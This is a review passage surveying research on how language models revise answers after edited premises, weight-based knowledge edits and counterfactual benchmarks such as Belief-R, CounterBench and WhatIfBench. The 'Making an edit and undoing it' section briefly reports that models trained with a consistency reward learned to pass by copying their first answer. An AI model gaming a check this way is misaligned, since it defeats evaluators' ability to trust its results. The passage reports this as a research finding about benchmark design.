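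GPT-4o also classified the causes of wrong final answers on problems that the tested model usually solved when given all the information in a single message. It traced 70–90% of the errors to the model's earlier responses, including over 70% for the 2025 models o3 and GPT-5-mini. In one example, the model had invented insurance that covered 80% of the cost of physical therapy. When the user supplied the hourly price, the model correctly calculated a total of \$3,000, then reduced it to \$600 to account for the invented insurance. This example comes from conversations that add information gradually, but an invented fact could survive a correction in the same way.

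Correct final responses resembled the preceding responses about as strongly as incorrect ones did. Reusing earlier work isn't a fault in itself, since the old method often still works after an edit.

Training results are the best evidence that revision is partly a separate skill. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for correct final answers and for responses that would have been likely if the model had seen the complete problem at once. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 improved from 81.4% to 89.8% on the corrected problems, while accuracy on single-message problems changed by no more than 3.3% across the trained models. Rewarding only correct answers raised the same model's score on corrected problems to 88.2%, so most of the gain came from practising on conversations with corrections rather than from the extra reward.

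### Keeping and changing beliefs over many turns

A correction can also bring back an option the model had ruled out. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, test this with BeliefTrack, a pair of puzzles in which the model lists every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. In one puzzle, it sees triples of numbers labelled "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. If (3, 8, 1) is labelled "no", the rule can't be "the sum is more than 10". If the user corrects the label to "yes", that rule becomes possible again and "the numbers are in ascending order" is ruled out.

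Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly on 60.0% of the number puzzles and 62.7% of similar puzzles about faulty circuits. It also failed on 47.0% and 43.2%, respectively, of the puzzles in which the new evidence was redundant and the list should have stayed the same. Much of its difficulty therefore did not come from corrections. The failure rates are high partly because a puzzle counted as failed if any of its three runs was wrong. If runs failed independently and every puzzle were equally hard, a 60% failure rate would mean that about 26% of single runs failed.

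Updates failed more often when the correction came long after the mistake. Instructions to keep track of the valid evidence didn't help, and on the number puzzles they raised the failure rate for updates from 60% to 69%. Training on the puzzles lowered the failure rate to 8%, even though the test used different hidden rules.

Two other benchmarks change the premises repeatedly. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025), in *ReviseQA*, add or remove facts and rules at each turn, and report that models often fail to stay logically consistent. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on 2,400 scenarios, using a formal theory of how a rational person should revise beliefs. Under repeated revision, the models both kept information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions but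 got worse faster over a series of them. A model that handles one premise edit well may therefore fail on several in a row.

### An older test, and a disputed answer

Belief-R, from June 2024, is an ancestor of these benchmarks. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, based it on a psychology experiment from 1989. In their example, a woman studies late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then gets one of two further premises:

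- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The premise about opening hours should change the answer to "she may or may not", because she can't study in a closed library. The premise about textbooks only gives her another reason to go, so the first answer should stand.

The test covered about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on items where the answer should change and its accuracy on items where it should stay the same. The best models scored about 50%. A model that always kept a correct first answer would also score 50%, and so would one that always switched to "may or may not". Models that did well on one kind of item tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that many leaned towards one of these habits. Asking for step-by-step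 reasoning made little difference.

However, some of the "wrong" answers are defensible, because the question asks what *necessarily* follows from the premises. In strict logic, having an essay to finish is still enough, whatever the library's opening hours. The official answer relies on common sense about libraries, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the roughly 65% of items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The second question also restates all the premises, so a model can answer it without using its first answer. Belief-R therefore partly tests how models interpret "if", and its low scores are weak evidence that revising is harder than starting afresh.

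### Making an edit and undoing it

Most of these tests need a reference answer for every edited item. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a check called *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, edits it and answers again, then reverses the edit and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. On the clinic item, the model might change 20 minutes to 25 and back to 20, and its answers should be 12:30, 13:15 and 12:30.

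Lin and colleagues tested six Llama, Phi and Qwen models with up to about 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, most of the models were more accurate than they were consistent. On CruxEval, which asks about the behaviour of short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Both were low on MATH. They take the GSM8K result as a sign of memorised answers, but a model that solves a problem without relying on a memorised answer can still be bad at inventing an edit and reversing it. In the failed examples they examined, the model usually reversed the edit incorrectly. One small Llama model repeated its edit instead of undoing it.

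A match between the first and third answers proves little, because all three answers are in the same response and the model can copy the first one. It could answer 12:30 all three times, ignoring both edits, and pass. It could also give the half-updated 12:45 as its second answer and still pass, since nobody checks that answer. When Lin and colleagues used the check as a training reward, they had to stop early to keep models from learning this shortcut. They suggest running the steps separately and passing on only the previous answer, which would prevent direct copying but require more compute.

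The check by itself therefore can't detect a failure to revise, because a model that never changes its answer would also give the correct final answer. It is more useful as a filter. Resampling responses until the first and last answers agreed took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' results on GSM8K questions with an appended condition, but gave mixed results on edited programs.

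### Facts written into the weights

In *knowledge editing*, researchers change a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, rather than its prompt, so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. The results can look much like a failure to revise an earlier answer.

In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) edited a model to place Pidgeon Island in Asia instead of Antarctica. When asked directly, the edited model answered that the island was in Asia. When asked whether the island was on the same continent as China, it generated the claims that Asia is the same continent as China and that Asia includes Australia, then concluded "yes". The answer is correct under the edit, but the reasoning never mentions the island.

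Their benchmark, ReCoE, has 5,010 questions that require comparing, sorting or counting facts. They tested models from the Tülu family, now obsolete, and measured how often the answer changed correctly from the old one to the new one. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model size | New facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.3% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
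| 13 billion | 44.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| 33 billion | 54.8% | 12.5% | not tested |

Fine-tuning here means further training on sentences that state the new facts. MEMIT instead alters the weights in a range of layers thought to store facts. Larger models used facts in the prompt much better than smaller ones did, but had no such advantage when the facts were in the weights.

Hua and colleagues divide the task into recalling the new facts $F$ and reasoning from them to the new answer $A$ to the question $Q$:

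$$P(A \mid Q) = P(F \mid Q) \times P(A \mid Q, F).$$

Fine-tuning mostly damaged recall. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned the individual facts, and its conclusions followed from its stated reasoning in 81% of responses, down from 87% before the edit. But the facts it recalled while reasoning often conflicted with the new ones. MEMIT did broader damage, leaving only 15% of the model's responses coherent.

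### Stored in the wrong place

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more mechanical explanation in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They edited GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, using ROME, a method that changes one of the layers through which a model processes text in sequence. In one example, the edit changes the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower, so the answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" should become "France".

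After edits to layer 5, an early layer, the model recalled the edited fact 92.5% of the time and the other fact 90.8% of the time. If it could always combine facts it knew, it should have correctly answered about 84% of the questions that needed both, but it answered 28.3%. When the edited fact was the second one needed, as when the Burj Khalifa is moved to Spain, it answered 3.9% correctly.

The model has to identify the building before it can look up the country. By the time it has identified the Burj Khalifa, processing may already have passed layer 5, where the new location is stored. Putting the fact in layer 20 raised the score on these questions to 10.0%, but the model then recalled the edited fact only 28.1% of the time when the wording changed. An edit can also be so strong that the model repeats it in answer to a different question. When asked for the country, the model sometimes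 answered "Eiffel Tower", from the fact it had just been given.

Storing copies of the fact in six layers raised average accuracy on the combined questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. It also disrupted other knowledge. In a separate test, the model preferred the correct answer to questions about related but unedited facts 17% of the time, down from 76% with a single edit.

These models had to answer immediately. If a model can write "The tallest building is the Eiffel Tower" before naming the country, it can start the second lookup from that sentence, which avoids the problem of layer order. ReCoE shows that written steps aren't always enough, because the model may never write down the edited fact.

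Unlike a weight edit, a premise edit in the prompt puts the new fact in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall it from memory and can reread it at every step. If someone trained a model on the clinic's timetable and then edited its weights, it might correctly say that appointments last 25 minutes and still say that the doctor finishes at 12:30, because the question about her finishing time didn't trigger recall of the new length. If the 25 minutes are in the prompt and the model still answers 12:30, failed recall can't be the reason. Low scores after weight editing therefore shouldn't count as evidence that models can't reason from an edited premise they have just read.

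## What if hidden facts must be inferred before the outcome is recomputed?

An edited item normally states every fact that the solver needs. Suppose that the builder instead leaves out the length of the doctor's break and says when she finished:

> A clinic opens at 9:00 and the doctor starts at once. Each appointment lasts 20 minutes. She sees 6 patients, takes a break, then sees 3 more. She finishes at 12:30. When would she have finished if each appointment had lasted 25 minutes?

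Nine appointments took three hours and she finished after three and a half, so the break lasted 30 minutes. With longer appointments and the same break, she would have finished at 13:15. Judea Pearl's theory of causation divides this kind of reasoning into three steps, as set out by Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*:

| Step | What the solver does | Clinic item |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | infers hidden facts from what happened | the break lasted 30 minutes |
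| Action | changes one variable and keeps the hidden facts | appointments last 25 minutes |
| Prediction | works out the new outcome | she finishes at 13:15 |

An *intervention* needs only the last two steps. The difference matters when the hidden facts vary from case to case. Suppose the break lasts 15 to 45 minutes, depending on the day. If appointments take 25 minutes tomorrow, the doctor could finish anywhere between 13:00 and 13:30. But if she finished at 12:30 on a past day with 20-minute appointments, she would have finished at exactly 13:15 with 25-minute ones, because we can infer the length of that day's break from her actual finishing time.

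In Pearl's notation, the value that $Y$ would have had if $X$ had been $x$ is

$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u),$$

where $u$ stands for the hidden facts, $M$ for the equations that connect the variables, and $M_x$ for the same equations with the one for $X$ replaced by the fixed value $x$. If the evidence $e$ doesn't reveal $u$ completely, abduction gives a probability $P(u \mid e)$ for each possible set of hidden facts.

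*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates the difference with a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Heads and tails each win half the time, so no experiment would show that switching guesses matters. But a player who has just won can infer how the coin landed, and therefore knows that the other guess would have lost.

Sometimes the known outcome doesn't determine the counterfactual answer. If we knew only that the doctor caught the 12:40 bus, her break could have been any length under 40 minutes. With 25-minute appointments she would have missed the bus even without a break, but with 21-minute appointments she would have caught it only if her break was shorter than 31 minutes, so the solver can't tell whether she would have caught it. *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions, labels counterfactuals "Conditional"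 when the facts don't determine the answer.

### Interventions called counterfactuals

By Pearl's definition, most benchmark items called counterfactual are interventions. When a benchmark builder changes 20 minutes to 25 and states everything else, the solver has nothing to infer about the past. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, October 2025) makes this criticism of tests including the base-9 arithmetic that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-4, where a solver only has to set the base and add.

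The same objection applies to an example from Lin and colleagues, who ask whether 6 is divisible by 2, supposing 6 is prime. It also applies to the edits in RE-IMAGINE's top level that overwrite a stated value, although Xu and colleagues modelled the benchmark's levels on Pearl's. Good scores on such items could be mistaken for evidence that a model can answer questions about particular past cases, such as whether a patient who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it.

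The reply is that most of these items were never meant to test whether models can infer hidden facts. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a skill learned under the usual conditions carries over to unusual ones, and they compare their altered worlds to interventions in Pearl's sense. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work they criticise is about robustness or bias, but still object that loose use of the word "counterfactual" misleads readers.

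That complaint is reasonable, but the items are no worse as tests of recomputation. Hidden facts would make wrong answers harder to interpret, because a model could miss the clinic question above by misjudging the break or by mishandling the longer appointments. A builder who wants to test only how a model handles the longer appointments should state the length of the break.

### The same problem with a value hidden or revealed

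Vashishtha and colleagues measured the cost of the extra step with pairs of problems. One of their printed Python functions has a visible input `x` and a hidden whole number `r` between 2 and 8:

```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

Say the function returned 23 when `x` was 20. Then `r` must be 3, since multiplying 20 by 5 or more would give at least 100. If `x` had been 10, the result would have been 3 − 10 = −7. The other version of the problem has the same code, observed result and new input, but its prompt also states that `r` was 3.

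The researchers made pairs of similar word problems. In one pair, the first problem gives a total of $353.88 for six catering trays. Each tray costs $68 less a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee, and the model has to find the total for 11 trays. The second problem adds that the fee is $0.50 per tray. The answer to both is $648.78.

This pairing controls for wording unusually well, because the two versions differ only by the few words that state the hidden value. Both versions also require the model to recompute the outcome for a new input, so most of that difficulty cancels out. The gap between them therefore measures how much performance falls when the model must infer a hidden fact, and is not an excess drop. To measure the effect of the premise edit as well, a researcher would need a version that keeps the original input.

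For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, the reported drop was 25 to 40 points. These are the shares of code problems that three models answered completely correctly without being told the hidden value:

| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else | 25.6% | 60.6% | 76.2% |
| Longer if-else | 32.9% | 59.0% | 90.2% |
| Three hidden values | 41.7% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
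| While loops | 4.4% | 46.9% | 74.4% |

The drop in accuracy varied greatly with the type of program. o4-mini was nearly perfect when it knew the hidden values, so it must have lost more than 50 points on programs with three hidden values but no more than ten on the longer if-else programs. On the word problems, eight other models averaged 69% with the value revealed and 53% without it. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%.

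Part of the drop on code comes from the scoring. Many of the functions return only a remainder or a rounded result, so several hidden values fit the observation and the model has to list every possible answer. The same thing would happen in the clinic example if the clock had only a minute hand. If it pointed to 30 when the doctor finished, her break could have lasted 30 minutes or 90, and with longer appointments she would have finished at 13:15 or 14:15. Under exact-match scoring, a model that gives only one of these times gets no credit. With partial credit, o4-mini's score on the short if-else programs rises from 76.2% to 91.1%, and GPT-4o's from 25.6% to 50.6%. Revealing the hidden value removes the need to list alternatives, so the drop in exact matches overstates how much abduction alone hurts performance.

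### Did the models fail to infer the hidden value?

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute most of the trouble to the abduction step. In their written reasoning, some models tried every possible hidden value, split the problem into needless cases, or simply picked a value. One response assumed that `r` was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex.

They then had o4-mini rate the reasoning from 1 to 5, once for planning (working backwards to the hidden value, then forwards to the new result) and once for execution (running the code correctly). Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher on execution but not on planning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion one in three of the four types of program.

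However, the planning marks may be too harsh. The grading instructions give the lowest mark to a solution that starts by trying all the values, even though that is a sound way to infer a number between 2 and 8. A solution can therefore get a low mark for a search that is inelegant but succeeds.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model inferred the hidden value, either. In the catering problem, the whole bill is proportional to the number of trays, so a model can multiply $353.88 by 11/6 to get $648.78 without finding the fee. In the clinic item, extending nine appointments by five minutes each adds 45 minutes to the day, which moves 12:30 to 13:15 regardless of the length of the break.

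Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, prove a general version of this. If the outcome is $y = f(x) + u$, with a hidden amount $u$, then the outcome for a new input $x'$ is

$$y' = f(x') + (y - f(x)),$$

so a solver can get it from the observed values. A similar formula exists whenever the input and the outcome together determine $u$. Miller and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on sequences of numbers that follow such a rule. A 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type came close to the lowest possible error, so this kind of model can learn to carry a hidden quantity over from one case to another. The experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose model will do so when it reads a word problem.

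A benchmark builder can remove the shortcut in the clinic item by changing the break instead of the appointments. If the break had been half as long, the doctor would have finished at 12:15, but the solver must infer that the break lasted 30 minutes to work this out. The builder can also ask separately how long the break was. If a model answers that question correctly 90% of the time and the revealed version 95% of the time, it should solve about 86% of the hidden versions, assuming the errors are independent. A much lower score would suggest that the model has trouble combining the two steps.

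### Imitation and reward

Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to train the skill into small Qwen2.5 models, using only short if-else programs. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the models learned to imitate worked solutions by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, they produced their own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was exactly right. These are the exact-match results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the values hidden:

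| Type of program | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Imitation helped a lot on the familiar type of program, much less on programs with more hidden values, and not at all on loops. Reinforcement learning did better on all four types and also improved results on the word problems, where imitation didn't help. But its advantage on familiar programs depended on model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, imitation reached 44.4% on short if-else programs and reinforcement learning reached 20.2%.

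The best result on loops was only 10.5%, from the 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. Ratings of the written reasoning suggest that the models trained by reinforcement learning usually planned correctly but made mistakes running the code. Comparing scores on the revealed versions before and after training would be a more direct check, because better code-running would raise those scores too, while better abduction would mainly narrow the gap.

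### Formal rules and nonsense names

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses formal causal rules to keep world knowledge out of the test. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions describe five to nine events with invented names such as "Ziklo". In the simplest type, each event causes the next, and the model must decide whether the last would occur without the first. Other types change two events at once, make one supposition on top of another, or add an observation.

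Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. But GPT-4o reached 75.8% when the prompt told it to extract the causal graph and reason through it, and 89.4% with a longer procedure that checks each result against the rules. The near-chance scores are therefore a poor guide to what these models could do with better instructions. With the first procedure, 86% of the errors occurred when the model worked out the consequences, after it had identified the causal relations correctly.

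These models are now old. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones on CounterBench. Scores ranged from 76.7% (Qwen3-Max) to 85.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Even the best model missed about one question in seven, which is surprising when the questions involve so few events. Ambiguous wording may be partly responsible, since "X causes V" doesn't strictly rule out V happening without X.

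CounterBench, which Vashishtha and colleagues cite as an example, is also open to their criticism. Even the printed questions that include an observation state the observed event directly, so the solver doesn't have to infer a hidden fact from its effects. There is also no matched question about what happens when the first event does occur. Adding one would be easy and would show how much of the error comes from the supposition and how much from following a chain of rules.

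### What-if questions without a correct answer

Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, WhatIfBench (August 2026), from 220 much less tightly defined questions drawn from sources such as the xkcd *What If* site and alternate-history forums. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. There is no single correct answer, since a model might reasonably write about slower growth of the mobile internet or about different portable devices.

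GPT-5.4 gives each response two scores. For the first, it breaks the response into claims, lists the causal links between them, and checks whether the text supports each link. For the second, it marks the response from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and explaining the mechanisms. The final score averages the two on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56.

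The ranking seems fairly solid, because the order stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. The absolute scores are less meaningful. GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 doesn't mean that it got 65% of the questions right, and a more lenient judge would raise every score, because the judge is instructed to reject a link by default and to choose the lower mark when in doubt.

Wang and colleagues use the term *premise drift* for a response that departs from the supposition, which is the closest error to failing to apply a premise edit. Among responses that scored below 60, they found it in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's, 30.3% of Claude's and 35–39% of the other models'. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common for every model, affecting 49–70% of these low-scoring responses, but they could occur just as easily in an essay about real events.

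This is why researchers can't calculate an excess drop from WhatIfBench. They would need the same model's scores on a matched question with the original premise and on a paraphrase of that question. The match for the smartphone question might be an essay question on how smartphones changed daily life. The false premise would explain almost none of GPT-5.5's lost points if the model scored 66 on that essay, but might explain many of them if it scored 90.

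Even with a matched essay, scores would be hard to compare because the criteria differ from question to question. A 66 on one essay and a 64 on another don't necessarily represent nearly equal performance. An open-ended question also has no single correct answer before or after the edit, so a grader can't check whether a model reached the new answer or repeated the old one.
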